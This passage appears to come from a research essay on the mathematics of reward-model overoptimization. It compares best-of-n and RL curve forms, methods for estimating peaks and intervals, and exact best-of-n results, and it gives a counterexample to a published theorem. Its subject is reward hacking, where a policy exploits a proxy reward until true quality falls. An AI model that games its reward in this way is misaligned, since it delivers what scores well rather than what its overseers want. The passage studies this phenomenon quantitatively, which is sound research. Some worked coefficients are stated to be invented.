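The best-of-n example from before (α = 1, β = 0.25) peaks at d = 2 with a height of 1. An RL curve with α = 0.847 and β = 0.5 has the same peak. All four coefficients are invented.

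| d | K (nats) | Best-of-n form | RL form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 25 | −1.25 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 100 | −15 | −3.0 |
| 20 | 400 | −80 | −13 |

When the RL and best-of-n curves share a peak at d = 2, the gap between them, as a fraction of the peak height, is x(x − 1 − log x), where x = d/2. Because log x is less than x − 1 except at x = 1, the RL curve is higher at every positive d except the peak. The gap does not exceed 0.16 up to d = 3, but it grows to 0.61 at d = 4, 12 at d = 10 and 67 at d = 20.

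This comparison is between formulas, not methods, since best-of-n sampling can't get anywhere near d = 10. Someone who has measured a rise, a peak and a modest decline, and then extrapolates to five times the peak distance, will get −15 or −3 depending on which formula they chose before fitting. Measurements up to d = 3 would have to be accurate to within about a tenth of the peak height to help much in choosing between the two.

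The choice of horizontal axis has a similar effect. A quadratic in K that starts from zero returns to zero at twice the peak's KL divergence, while a quadratic in d returns at four times. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* plots win rates against both d and the square root of an estimated forward KL divergence, which averages over the initial policy's responses instead of the optimized policy's. The win rates rise and fall in much the same way on both axes, and the paper fits the RL form to each, which puts the zero crossing at e times the peak distance. Both fits can be right only if the two distances stay in proportion from the peak to the crossing. They do for small changes in the policy, because the two divergences are then nearly equal, but they need not for larger changes.

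### The formulas that Gao and colleagues tried and dropped

In an appendix, Gao and colleagues list two alternatives to the RL form that have a finite slope at the origin:

R(d) = d(α − β log(1 + d)), and

R(d) = d(α − βd^γ), with γ as a third coefficient.

The logarithmic alternative extrapolated substantially worse than the form the researchers kept. The power form needed an extra coefficient, and its best fits had small values of γ. They took this as support for the RL form, because a power form with small γ is close to it.

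The reason is that d^γ equals e^(γ log d), which is about 1 + γ log d as long as γ log d is small. The bracket then becomes

α − βd^γ ≈ (α − β) − βγ log d,

which is the bracket of the RL form with α − β in place of α and βγ in place of β. Gao and colleagues justify it with the limit that showed their logarithm to be natural, where 1/n corresponds to γ. At the other end, setting γ = 1 gives d(α − βd), the best-of-n form. The two forms are therefore members of one family, and the difference between them is the value of γ.

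To approximate an RL curve whose β is 0.5, the power form needs βγ = 0.5, so β is 5 when γ is 0.1 and 50 when γ is 0.01. α grows along with β, and in the matched example it would be about 5.8 and 51, respectively. Since α is also the slope at the origin, that slope is finite but far above the 1.41 limit for normal gold scores. A small γ therefore leaves the RL form's problem near the origin mostly unsolved.

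### One number sets the whole shape

The appendix stops at the limit, but the family's geometry takes only a few more lines. Suppose α, β and γ are positive. The slope of the power form is α − β(1 + γ)d^γ, which is zero where

d*^γ = α/(β(1 + γ)).

The curve itself returns to zero where d0^γ = α/β. Dividing the second by the first removes both coefficients:

d0/d* = (1 + γ)^(1/γ).

The ratio of the zero crossing to the peak therefore depends on γ alone. In units of the peak, the full curve is

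R/R* = x(1 + γ − x^γ)/γ,

which reduces to 2x − x² at γ = 1 and approaches x(1 − log x) as γ goes to zero. Differentiating twice gives −(1 + γ)x^(γ−1), so the curvature at the peak is −(1 + γ).

| γ | Zero crossing ÷ peak, in d | Zero crossing ÷ peak, in K | Curvature at the peak | R/R* at twice the peak distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.73 | 3.0 | −3 | −1.00 |
| 1 (best-of-n form) | 2.00 | 4.0 | −2 | 0.00 |
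| 0.5 | 2.25 | 5.1 | −1.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.1 | 2.59 | 6.7 | −1.1 | 0.56 |
| approaching 0 (RL form) | 2.72 | 7.4 | −1 | 0.61 |
| −0.5 | 4.00 | 16.0 | −0.5 | 0.83 |

The last row shows that the ratio of the zero-crossing distance to the peak distance can exceed e. When γ, α and β are all negative, the formula still rises to a peak and falls. At γ = −0.5 it is a multiple of √d minus a multiple of d, and it crosses zero at four times the peak distance. As γ approaches −1, the ratio grows without limit. The RL form, with its logarithm, is one point on a continuous range.

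The family also links parts of the curve that have no obvious connection. A fit with γ free can estimate the curvature from points around the peak, and the curvature then determines the zero crossing, however far away it is. The slope at the origin also constrains the crossing. In the earlier RL example, with a peak of 1.5 at d = 5, suppose someone switches to the power form and requires the slope at the origin to stay within the 1.41 limit. The slope is 0.3(1 + γ)/γ, so γ must be at least 0.27, and the crossing can be at most 2.42 times as far out as the peak. This requirement on the first few updates moves the predicted crossing from 185 nats to about 147 or less, without using any measurement near the crossing.

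### The form with log(1 + d)

This candidate also has two coefficients, but its shape isn't fixed in the same way. Its peak and zero crossing satisfy

α/β = log(1 + d*) + d*/(1 + d*) and d0 = e^(α/β) − 1.

When α/β is small, the peak and the zero crossing are both at small d, where log(1 + d) is close to d. The curve is then nearly a parabola, and the ratio of the zero-crossing distance to the peak distance d* is close to 2. When α/β is large, log(1 + d) is close to log d at both points, and the ratio approaches e. The ratio rises smoothly between these limits, from 2.05 at d* = 0.1 to 2.30 at d* = 1, 2.56 at d* = 5 and 2.71 at d* = 100. The curvature at the peak, again in units of the peak, is −(2 + d*)/(1 + d*), which goes from −2 to −1 as α/β increases.

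The difference comes from the 1, which marks a particular distance. In the other two-coefficient forms, adjusting α and β can offset a change of scale. Here it can't, so measuring K in bits instead of nats would change which curves the formula can produce.

In this form, the peak distance determines the ratio of the crossing distance to the peak distance. A researcher who used the form would see the ratio vary from run to run and might mistake that variation for a result. With a peak at d = 2 and height 1, the curve must cross zero at d = 4.84, and it falls to −19 by d = 20, where the RL form is at −13.

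Gao and colleagues don't describe how the extrapolations went wrong. One plausible explanation is that the log(1 + d) form bends down too sharply. For the same peak, it is always below the RL form, so if the real curves were close to the RL form, coefficients fitted to the early part would tend to predict too steep a fall later. Gao and colleagues also mention replacing the 1 with a learned ε, which adds a third coefficient. Like the power family with γ between 0 and 1, this version ranges between the RL and best-of-n forms. It becomes the RL form as ε shrinks to zero and the best-of-n form as ε grows, because log(ε + d) is close to log ε + d/ε when ε is large.

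### The same curves in fisheries

Fisheries scientists also use this family, and they have seen that the choice of shape can affect their conclusions. They plot surplus production, roughly the catch that a fish stock can replace each year, against the stock's biomass. Production is zero when there are no fish and when the stock is at its natural maximum. The peak in between is the maximum sustainable yield.

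Li, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-Driven Variation in Yellowfin Tuna Productivity in the Western and Central Pacific*, write the family with an exponent n, which is 1 + γ here. At n = 2 it is the Schaefer model, the same parabola as the best-of-n form. As n approaches 1 it becomes the Fox model, which matches the RL form. They give the biomass at the peak as (1/n)^(1/(n−1)) of the natural maximum, the reciprocal of the ratio derived above. They ran the assessment with n fixed at 2, set to the Fox limit, and left free.

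Fisheries researchers often infer the peak from the crossing, because unfished reefs give some idea of the natural maximum biomass, where the curve crosses zero. *Sustainable reference points for multispecies coral reef fisheries* estimated that maximum from remote reefs and marine reserves and used a curve of the RL form, which put peak production at 1/e, or 37%, of the maximum. The other shapes tried all fitted the recovery data relatively well, though the chosen one predicted best. They put the peak at a higher biomass, so more reefs fell short of it, and the share classed as a conservation concern rose from 77% to 85% of sites and from 53% to 71% of jurisdictions. Inferring the crossing of a gold-reward curve from its peak is the same inference in reverse, usually without data comparable to those from unfished reefs.

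### What a two-coefficient fit cannot report as a finding

If one fits the RL form to twenty training runs and plots each fit's zero crossing against its peak distance, all twenty points will fall exactly on a straight line with slope e. The formula guarantees this as long as every fitted β is positive. The line would appear even if the gold scores were random numbers, so it is not evidence of a regularity in the runs. With the best-of-n form, the slope would be 2.

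The formula also fixes the shape of the curve around the peak. A best-of-n fit always has equal losses at equal distances on either side, while an RL fit always falls more slowly than it rose. This affects advice about stopping early or late, but only slightly. Gold reward stays within 5% of its maximum for distances up to about 18% either side of the peak at γ = 2, and about 32% in the RL limit. The same change in γ matters more for predicting the zero crossing, which moves from three times the peak's KL divergence to more than seven times.

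The formulas also allow the curve to turn at most once. In each of them, the slope changes in only one direction as d grows, so it can cross zero at most once, even when γ or ε is free. If gold reward fell, recovered and fell again, the fitted curve would still be one smooth hump, and the second rise would appear only as errors around it. Gold reward can recover after a fall on a single prompt, as it did on the sponge riddle.

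Every formula here that has a peak also falls without limit past it, whether or not gold reward could do so. The fall comes from the terms that α and β multiply, so it would remain even if a fit gave both values accurately to three digits.

A formula can also rule out a fall in advance. Aouad and colleagues propose that the achievable gain grows like √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Taken literally, with M = 300,000 the gain grows with d until K reaches 12.6 nats, then stays flat. It never falls, because their theorem allows the policy any divergence up to K, and raising that limit can't make the best available policy worse. The proxy in their proof is also the expected gold reward given the comparison data, and optimizing that can't lower expected gold reward. Neither the flat stretch in this formula nor the fall in the other two is a finding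 about overoptimization.

Their experiments give another example of data that barely distinguish formulas. They fitted the highest gold reward reached by each of ten proxies as a function of M, with two free coefficients each time. √log M explained 99.2% of the variance and log M explained 99.0%, but the log M formula predicts noticeably larger gains from more data.

### What the small γ is worth

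Unlike the features above, the fitted γ could have come out differently. If the RL curves were parabolas, γ should have been near 1. It was small, which is evidence that the curves are closer in shape to the RL form, and therefore that part of that form's shape is more than a convention.

The small γ may be weak evidence about how the curve falls after its peak. Gao and colleagues give no values or error ranges for γ, and when γ is small, very different pairs of α and β produce almost the same curve, which makes all three hard to determine. More importantly, a single γ describes the whole curve. At a tenth of the peak distance, the RL form already has 33% of its peak gain, while the parabola has 19%. A run that improves quickly at the start will therefore lower the fitted γ, even if few of its measurements are past the peak. The small γ could largely reflect the rise, in which case the ratio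 of e, which describes the fall, would rest on measurements taken before the peak.

The paper reports no best-of-n fit with γ left free. The evidence for γ = 1 is that the two-coefficient form later predicted new data well. This rules out shapes that differ a lot from a parabola up to d = 3.2, but it doesn't show how much γ could vary. Since the best-of-n curves already exist as smooth averages over a large pool of samples, refitting them with γ free would take almost no extra work.

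## Estimating the peak from measurements

Once the peak has been estimated from a fit, the formula determines the rest of the curve, so most of the work is in estimating the peak well. The steps are to choose a form, fit it, convert α and β to the peak distance d* and peak height R*, and calculate an interval for d*. The coefficients and error sizes in the worked examples are invented.

### Choosing a form and fitting it

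The ratio R/d is α − βd in the best-of-n form and α − β log d in the RL form. The first is a straight line when plotted against d, and the second when plotted against log d. Plotting R/d both ways shows which form fits the data better, provided the data cover a wide enough range.

The earlier RL example (α = 0.783, β = 0.3, peak at d = 5) shows how wide the range of d must be to tell the two forms apart. Suppose the measurements run from d = 1 to d = 10. On the plot against d, a straight line joining the two ends misses the curve at d = 5 by 0.18. That is 0.88 in gold reward, more than half the peak height, so the plot is visibly curved. If the measurements run only from d = 3 to d = 7, the gap at d = 5 is 0.13 in gold reward, or 9% of the peak height, and a fitted line would make it smaller by spreading the error between the middle and the ends. When both plots look straight, it is more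 honest to fit both forms and report both peaks.

Points near the origin need care because dividing by a small d magnifies their errors. An error of 0.05 in gold reward becomes 0.11 in R/d at d = 0.44 (best-of-2), but only 0.017 at d = 3. An error in the initial policy's mean score is worse, because gold reward is measured as the gain over that mean, so every point shifts by the same amount. Dividing by d turns this constant shift into a curve that is steepest near zero, much like a logarithm, and can therefore make best-of-n data look like the RL form. An easy remedy is to score many more responses from the initial policy than from any other.

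The plots are for choosing a form, but the fit should use R. Least squares on R/d gives each point a weight of 1/d², so a measurement at d = 0.5 counts 36 times as much as one at d = 3. Both formulas are linear in α and β, so an ordinary regression without an intercept can fit R directly, with columns d and −d² for the best-of-n form, or d and −d log d for the RL form.

Either form's expression for d* can give the distance of a minimum instead of a peak, depending on the signs of the coefficients, so the signs need checking before the coefficients are converted. For best-of-n, the curve can be calculated directly from the scored responses for n up to the size of the sample pool, so a fit is needed only for larger n.

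### An interval for the peak distance

The best-of-n form peaks at a distance of α/(2β), so if the data are consistent with a β close to zero, they are also consistent with an extremely distant peak. The delta method, a common shortcut, approximates this ratio as a linear function of α and β near their estimates, so it always returns a finite, symmetric interval, even when the data do not justify one.

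Fieller's method avoids this by asking, for each distance θ, whether the data are compatible with a slope of zero there. The estimated slope at θ is α − 2βθ, and its variance is

V_α − 4θC + 4θ²V_β,

where V_α and V_β are the variances of the two estimates and C is their covariance. The 95% interval contains every θ at which the slope is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. (If the size of the errors is itself estimated from a few residuals, a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution replaces 1.96.) Squaring this condition gives a quadratic inequality in θ, which can be solved by hand.

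For the RL form the slope is α − β − β log θ, and the same steps give an interval for log d*.

The table applies both methods to the best-of-n example with its peak at d = 2. The measurements start at d = 0.5 and are spaced 0.5 apart, each with an independent error of 0.1. In every row the estimates happen to equal the true values, α = 1 and β = 0.25, so only the range of the data changes between rows.

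| Last measurement (d) | β ÷ its standard error | Delta method, 95% | Fieller's method, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 7.3 | 1.77 to 2.23 | 1.82 to 2.30 |
| 2.5 | 4.8 | 1.59 to 2.41 | 1.70 to 2.69 |
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.18 to 2.82 | 1.51 to 4.61 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.16 to 3.84 | 1.21 upwards, no limit |

The two methods nearly agree when the data extend well past the peak. When the data stop at the peak, Fieller's upper limit is 4.61 (21 nats) and the delta method's is 2.82 (8 nats). In the last row, β is not significantly different from zero, so the data can't rule out a curve that keeps rising, but the delta method still gives a finite upper limit. *Confidence bounds for the extremum determined by a quadratic regression* found in simulations that Fieller intervals can contain the true turning point far more reliably than delta-method intervals, unless the estimate of the squared term is very precise.

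In the first row, the errors in α and β have a correlation of 0.97, because a steeper start can offset a stronger bend. Most of the error therefore cancels in the ratio. Leaving out the covariance C would widen the delta interval from 1.77–2.23 to 1.37–2.63, so separate error bars for α and β are not enough to calculate an interval for the peak.

A profile likelihood also gives an interval for d*. For each trial value of d*, we find the R* that fits best and record the sum of squared errors. The interval contains every d* whose sum exceeds the minimum by less than 1.96² times the error variance. For the two forms here, with normal errors of known size, this interval matches Fieller's exactly. The profile likelihood also works when γ in the power form is free, where Fieller's method no longer applies directly.

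Intervals for the RL form are lopsided in nats because the formula for the peak contains an exponential. In the example with a peak at 25 nats, seven measurements from d = 1 to d = 7 with errors of 0.1 give an interval of 19 to 37 nats. If the measurements stop at the peak, d = 5, the interval widens to between 14 and 65 nats.

### Errors that a regression does not count

These intervals assume independent errors, which real curves seldom have. Points on a best-of-n curve come from one pool of samples, and checkpoints of an RL run are usually evaluated on the same prompts. An unlucky choice of prompts then shifts the whole curve, and the regression's standard errors don't account for this shift.

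A bootstrap over prompts deals with this. Each repeat samples prompts from the original set with replacement, keeping each prompt's scores at every d together, then rebuilds the curve, refits it and records the peak. After a thousand or so repeats, the middle 95% of the recorded peaks gives the interval. Some resamples may give a negative β, about 7% of them in a case like the last row of the table. In the best-of-n form, a curve with negative β has no peak, so these resamples should be counted with those whose peaks are too far away to locate. Dropping them, or averaging in their negative distances, makes the peak look closer and better measured than it is.

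Resampling prompts still treats the trained models as fixed. A second RL run with another random seed would follow a slightly different curve, as would a run against a proxy trained on the same data in a different order. Measuring this variation requires repeated runs, and a bootstrap that also draws from several runs will include it.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) show in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* how much ratings can change between nearby measurements. They trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges, and rated the results with a separate 32B judge on the Elo scale, which converts wins and losses into ratings. One policy's rating rose from 414 at step 450 to 542 at step 460, the highest in its run. Taking the highest point as the peak would therefore mean relying on one measurement that was 128 points above the previous one.

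Raychev and colleagues correctly reselect the peak in each of 200 bootstrap resamples, since keeping the original peak would ignore uncertainty about its location. In the most striking case, the peaks reached with two kinds of judge differed by 302 points, with an interval from 158 to 573. They caution that these intervals still don't account for variation across training seeds or the dependence between comparisons that share a prompt. They couldn't resample by prompt afterwards because their stored results had no prompt identifiers.

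Aouad and colleagues, for example, estimated the peak without the formula by taking the highest mean gold reward on a grid of n up to 8,192, averaged over 128 prompts. This method needs no assumption about the curve's shape, but it can't find a peak beyond the grid, so a maximum at the last point gives only a lower bound on the peak distance. It also overstates the peak's height, because the highest of several noisy values tends to have a positive error. Among ten equally good checkpoints with independent errors of 0.05, the highest score is on average 0.08 too high. The bias is smaller for best-of-n curves from a single pool, because the errors at neighbouring points are correlated.

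### Testing whether there is a turn at all

An interval for the peak distance assumes that the curve has a peak. Economists studying hump-shaped relationships often test for one by checking that the squared term in a quadratic regression is significant. Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, argue that this test is flawed and derive an exact one. Their test for a hump requires the slope to be significantly positive at the lower end of a chosen range and significantly negative at the upper end. Mehlum (2007) announced *utest*, an add-on for the statistics program Stata that runs the test after a regression.

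In the second row of the table, which uses data up to d = 2.5, β is 4.8 standard errors above zero and the estimated peak is inside the range, so the fit passes the usual check easily. But the slope at d = 2.5 is −0.25 with a standard error of 0.157, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.055. These data show that the curve bends, but don't quite show that it has begun to fall. With data up to d = 3, the slope at the end is −0.5, four standard errors below zero.

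Even the exact test assumes that the curve is a parabola, so a significant fall at the end of the fitted curve is evidence of a fall in gold reward only if a parabola has the right shape there.

### A curve that never turns

The curve R = 1 − e^(−d) rises ever more slowly towards 1 and never falls. Error-free measurements at d = 0.5 and d = 1.5 would give 0.393 and 0.777. Fitting the best-of-n form exactly to both points gives α = 0.921 and β = 0.269, and fitting the RL form gives α = 0.617 and β = 0.245.

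| d | K (nats) | True curve | Best-of-n form | RL form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.99 | −2.12 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.00 | −17.69 | 0.53 |

Between the two measurements, both forms are accurate to within about 0.02. But both have false peaks, at d = 1.7 (K = 2.9) for the best-of-n form and d = 4.6 (K = 21) for the RL form.

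This would happen with any rising curve that starts from zero and bends downward. On such a curve R/d falls as d grows, so fitting either form through two of its points gives a positive β, and so a peak. A fitted peak beyond the last measurement is therefore evidence only of diminishing returns.

More data don't always help. A least-squares fit of the best-of-n form to six points on the same curve, from d = 0.5 to d = 3, puts the peak at d = 2.54, inside the measured range. If each point had an error of 0.03, the fitted slope at d = 3 would be 3.6 standard errors below zero, and the exact test would indicate a hump with high confidence. The fit misses the points by at most 0.06, which is easy to overlook.

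If the fitted form is right, refitting it over different stretches of the data should give the same peak, apart from noise. The best-of-n form peaks at d = 2.5 when fitted through the points at d = 1 and d = 3, but at d = 4.2 when fitted through those at d = 2 and d = 6. The RL form's peak moves from 4.6 to 3.3 and then to 4.4. A best-of-n peak that moves to larger d as the fit uses points at larger d is a sign that the curve is levelling off.

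### How far past the peak to measure

The best way to avoid misestimating the peak is to keep measuring until gold reward has visibly fallen, and a 10% drop from the peak is a reasonable target. In the best-of-n form, gold reward falls short of its peak by a fraction (d/d* − 1)², which equals 0.1 at 1.32 times the peak distance d*, or 1.73 times the peak's KL divergence. In the RL form, the ratio of gold reward to its peak is x(1 − log x), where x = d/d*. This ratio falls to 0.9 at x = 1.48, or 2.19 times the peak's KL divergence.

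For RL, if the peak is at 25 nats, measurements need to extend to 55 nats. Without a KL penalty, getting that far takes about one and a half times as many steps as reaching the peak.

For best-of-n, the number of samples needed to see gold reward fall 10% below its peak depends on where the peak is. If the peak is at n = 147, it takes about 2,800 samples. If the peak is at n = 1,000, it takes about 76,000, more than the largest experiment in the 2022 paper used. A pool of 60,000 samples per prompt can show a 10% drop only if the peak is below about n = 870, and a pool of 12,500 only if it is below about n = 350.

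The comparison also needs enough prompts. Suppose the peak height is one standard deviation of gold score, so the drop is 0.1 in those units, and the difference between two policies' scores on the same prompt has a standard deviation of 1. An 80% chance of detecting the drop at the 5% significance level then requires about 800 prompts with one response each. If the peak is half as high, it requires four times as many prompts. Averaging several responses to each prompt reduces the number needed because it reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't reduce the variation in the policies' true difference from prompt to prompt.

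### How well the forms have predicted

The best evidence for either form is that Gao and colleagues predicted the best-of-n results between n = 1,000 and n = 60,000 in advance. An appendix figure in the 2022 paper shows this prediction beside the RL extrapolation. The extrapolation mainly tests whether the early part of a curve determines the coefficients well enough, because they had already seen the later part when they chose the RL form.

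The best-of-n form could have failed its test. In the example with its peak at n = 147, an RL form that matches the best-of-n form at n = 10 and n = 1,000 would be at 0.88 at n = 60,000, while the best-of-n form is at 0.66. Measurements accurate to 0.1 would separate the two. The proxy scores are further evidence that a form can fail such a test. Gao and colleagues tried to model those scores as well, but the fits were consistently too low at higher KL. A straight line in d looked right for the best-of-n proxy scores but fitted poorly.

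Still, the prediction extends d by only 30%, while the zero crossing is at twice the peak distance. Gao and colleagues judge the extrapolations by eye from plots. They don't give the size of the errors or report how other formulas would have done on the best-of-n data. All the quantitative results come from one set of prompts and one gold model, although they mention "visually similar results" on WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser.

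### Later fits

The win-rate fits in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* cover direct preference optimization (DPO) and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. All three train the language model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, but they use different loss functions. Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters were trained to summarize Reddit posts, with seven strengths of the constraint that keeps a model near its starting point. GPT-4 compared the summaries with those in the dataset.

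Under the looser constraints, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the training data and then fell. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

A quadratic in d fitted about as well as the RL form, and only the quadratic in K did clearly worse, so the results support using the square root more strongly than they support using the logarithm. Near the origin, a quadratic in K rises in proportion to K, while the other two forms rise much faster.

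The data could hardly have distinguished the RL form from a parabola in d. Each win rate came from 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points when the rate is near 50%. If the peak gain were 20 points, a 10% drop from it would be only 2 points, less than the standard error. Each configuration was trained only once, and the paper reports no error bars.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, fitted the RL form but defined d as the average gap between the log probabilities per token that the model gives to the preferred and the rejected response. The fits cover two models, each trained with six settings of a cutoff that controls how far the gap can grow, and win rates again stand in for gold reward. Wu and colleagues call the relationship accurate but don't test another formula. Their d is not a distance from the initial policy, and it need not be zero before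 training. The good fit therefore suggests that d(α − β log d) can match many smooth, hump-shaped curves, which makes such a fit weaker evidence that the formula is right.

Raychev and colleagues fitted curves against KL divergence early in their 2026 study of story writing, but they don't offer those fits as evidence because they could no longer reconstruct how the KL values had been processed. Some values had been smoothed before they were saved. Others were negative, which a true KL divergence can't be, and which leaves d, its square root, undefined. Anyone planning to estimate a peak should save the unsmoothed KL estimate with every checkpoint, along with each prompt's gold score.

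## What best-of-n does exactly: how many turns, and where it ends

Best-of-n sampling is simple enough that its gold-reward curve needs no fitted formula. Let g(u) be the mean gold score, over all prompts, of responses at proxy quantile u. The best of n draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ at quantile u, so its expected gold score is

R(n) = ∫ g(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, with u running from 0 to 1.

R(1), the initial policy's score, is the plain average of g. Subtracting R(1) from R(n) gives the gold reward. The sampler contributes only the weights n·uⁿ⁻¹, so g contains everything specific to a proxy.

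The same integral also describes reinforcement learning in one special case. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that, for continuous scores, the best possible policy under a KL limit is identical to best-of-n if and only if the proxy score is a constant plus a positive multiple of log u. An ideal RL optimizer of such a proxy would follow the best-of-n curve.

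### An exact curve beside a fitted one

Khalaf and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with an invented g proportional to u¹²(1 − u). Gold score rises until u = 12/13, where roughly the top 8% of responses by proxy score begin, then falls to zero at the response with the highest proxy score. The expected gold score under best-of-n is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)), which is highest at both n = 12 and n = 13 and returns to its n = 1 value at n = 156.

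If any positive p replaces 12, the zero crossing is at n = p(p + 1) and the peak is at the square root of that. The crossing in this family is therefore at the square of the peak's n, whereas under the best-of-n form it is at about one twentieth of the fourth power of the peak's n. The table compares the exact curve for p = 12 with a best-of-n form that has the same peak, giving gold reward as a share of the peak height in both columns.

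| n | d | Exact curve | Best-of-n form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.71 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 156 | 2.01 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | −0.31 | 0.16 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | −0.38 | −1.24 |
| 1 billion | 4.44 | −0.38 | −5.28 |

The exact curve crosses zero at 1.59 times the peak distance instead of twice, and then it levels off, so the fixed ratio of 2 is not a property of best-of-n sampling. Real proxies presumably don't look like this one, since the best-of-n form fitted Gao and colleagues' curves well.

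### Where the curve ends

Integrating by parts gives

R(n) = g(1) − ∫ g′(u)·uⁿ du.

As n grows, uⁿ shrinks to zero at every u below 1, so if g is smooth, R(n) tends to g(1), the mean gold score of the responses with the highest proxy scores.

When g is smooth near u = 1, the remaining gap is about g′(1)/(n + 1). It closes very fast as d increases, because n grows roughly as e^(d²). A curve can keep bending downward in d, as a parabola does, only if g keeps changing at ever more extreme quantiles.

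There is little data on those quantiles. At n = 60,000, half of the selected responses come from the top 12 in a million. At n = 24 million, where the earlier best-of-n example crossed zero, half come from the top 3 in 100 million, and a pool of 60,000 responses has less than a 1 in 500 chance of containing any of them. Extending the parabola to its zero crossing therefore means guessing the quality of responses that nobody has sampled.

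### What the fitted tail says about responses

Call 1/(1 − u) the rarity of a response, so that a response at the edge of the top 1% has a rarity of 100. Suppose gold score falls by β each time rarity grows by a factor of e, so that g(u) = −β log(1/(1 − u)). Integrating by parts again, the mean loss is β times

∫ (1 − uⁿ)/(1 − u) du = ∫ (1 + u + … + uⁿ⁻¹) du = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

This sum is the n-th harmonic number, which is close to log n + 0.58. A single draw has a mean loss of β, and going from one draw to n adds a loss within 0.58β of βK, the falling term of the best-of-n form. The fitted tail is therefore what we would see if gold reward kept falling by the same amount for every e-fold increase in rarity, without limit.

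The rising term can be read similarly. If proxy scores are normal and gold score rises in proportion to them, best-of-n raises gold score roughly in proportion to √log n, or to d. The rarity of a normal score z standard deviations above the mean grows roughly as e^(z²/2), so if gold score falls by a fixed amount per e-fold increase in rarity, the loss is roughly proportional to z². A parabola in d therefore corresponds approximately to a gold score that is a parabola in the proxy score. A parabola is a natural first guess for a curved relationship, which may be part of why the form fits.

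A bounded gold score can't keep falling like that. Suppose it falls at the same rate until the top 0.1% of responses, then stays level. The k-th term of the harmonic sum is then multiplied by 0.999ᵏ, so the loss can't exceed β log 1,000, or 6.91β.

| n | Loss if the fall never stops (units of β) | Loss if it stops at the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 2.92 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 5.09 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 6.69 |
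| 10,000 | 9.79 | 6.91 |
| 60,000 | 11.58 | 6.91 |

The curves for the two cases are almost indistinguishable up to n = 100, although one has no floor and the other has by then fallen most of the way to its floor.

### A distance that grows after the policy stops

At large n, the formula used for the horizontal axis can also overstate K. The formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, measures exactly how far best-of-n shifts the distribution of u. But a response with probability 0.25 under the initial policy occupies a quarter of the range of u, and the formula counts movement of weight within that quarter even though it doesn't change the text. Merging the values of u that give the same response can never increase the KL divergence, so the formula is only an upper bound on K.

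In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, best-of-n picks the better one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. This reaches 99.9% by n = 10, and the policy barely changes after that. The plotted d still rises from 1.18 to 2.43 between n = 10 and n = 1,000, so the curve has a long flat stretch.

Beirami and colleagues show that the excess grows at least about as fast as log(nε) once the n draws are likely to include the response the proxy scores highest, where ε is that response's probability. With L equally likely responses, the true K levels off at around n = L. For a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at about n = 20.

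One constructed case has five possible answers. The highest-scoring answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four are equally likely. The true K levels off near log 4, or 1.4 nats, and then climbs again once n is large enough for the rare answer to appear among the samples. Gold reward would also stay level for a while and then move towards the rare answer's score, so a flat stretch does not prove that a curve has reached its end.

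To correct the axis, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only n and the selected response's probability ε under the initial policy. It agrees with the usual formula when nε is small. As nε grows, it approaches log(1/ε), the true K of a policy that always returns that response. They conjecture that the estimator's average never falls below the true K, and tens of thousands of random numerical cases support this, but they have no proof.

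### The theorem that the curve turns at most once

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues state that as n grows, expected gold score is either monotone or has exactly one turning point, which would be a very useful result. The theorem also covers other samplers with one adjustable parameter, provided they meet two conditions, both of which best-of-n satisfies. Raising the parameter must shift weight towards higher quantiles in every pairwise comparison (strict total positivity of order 2), and the derivative of the log density with respect to the parameter must increase with the quantile u. The gold reward need only be bounded and non-negative.

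The theorem allows only the same four patterns as the best-of-n form, and by a corollary, the slopes of g at its two ends determine which one occurs. Positive slopes at both ends give steady improvement, and negative slopes at both ends give immediate decline. A positive slope at u = 0 and a negative slope at u = 1 give a rise and then a fall, and the opposite signs give a fall and then a rise.

If there is a single peak, the best n satisfies

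∫ g(u)(1 + n log u)uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0,

which is the condition that R(n) has zero slope. The weight on g is negative below the quantile e^(−1/n) and positive above it, so at the best n the gold scores on the two sides balance. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm, HedgeTune, takes a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to quantiles, and searches numerically for the n that solves this equation.

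### A curve that turns twice

The theorem as printed is false. Take

g(u) = u − u⁵ + 0.5u²⁰⁰,

which is bounded and never negative. It rises to 0.54 at u = 0.67, falls to 0.08 at u = 0.98, and climbs back to 0.5 at u = 1. Each power of u integrates easily, and the exact curve is

R(n) = n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 5) + 0.5n/(n + 200).

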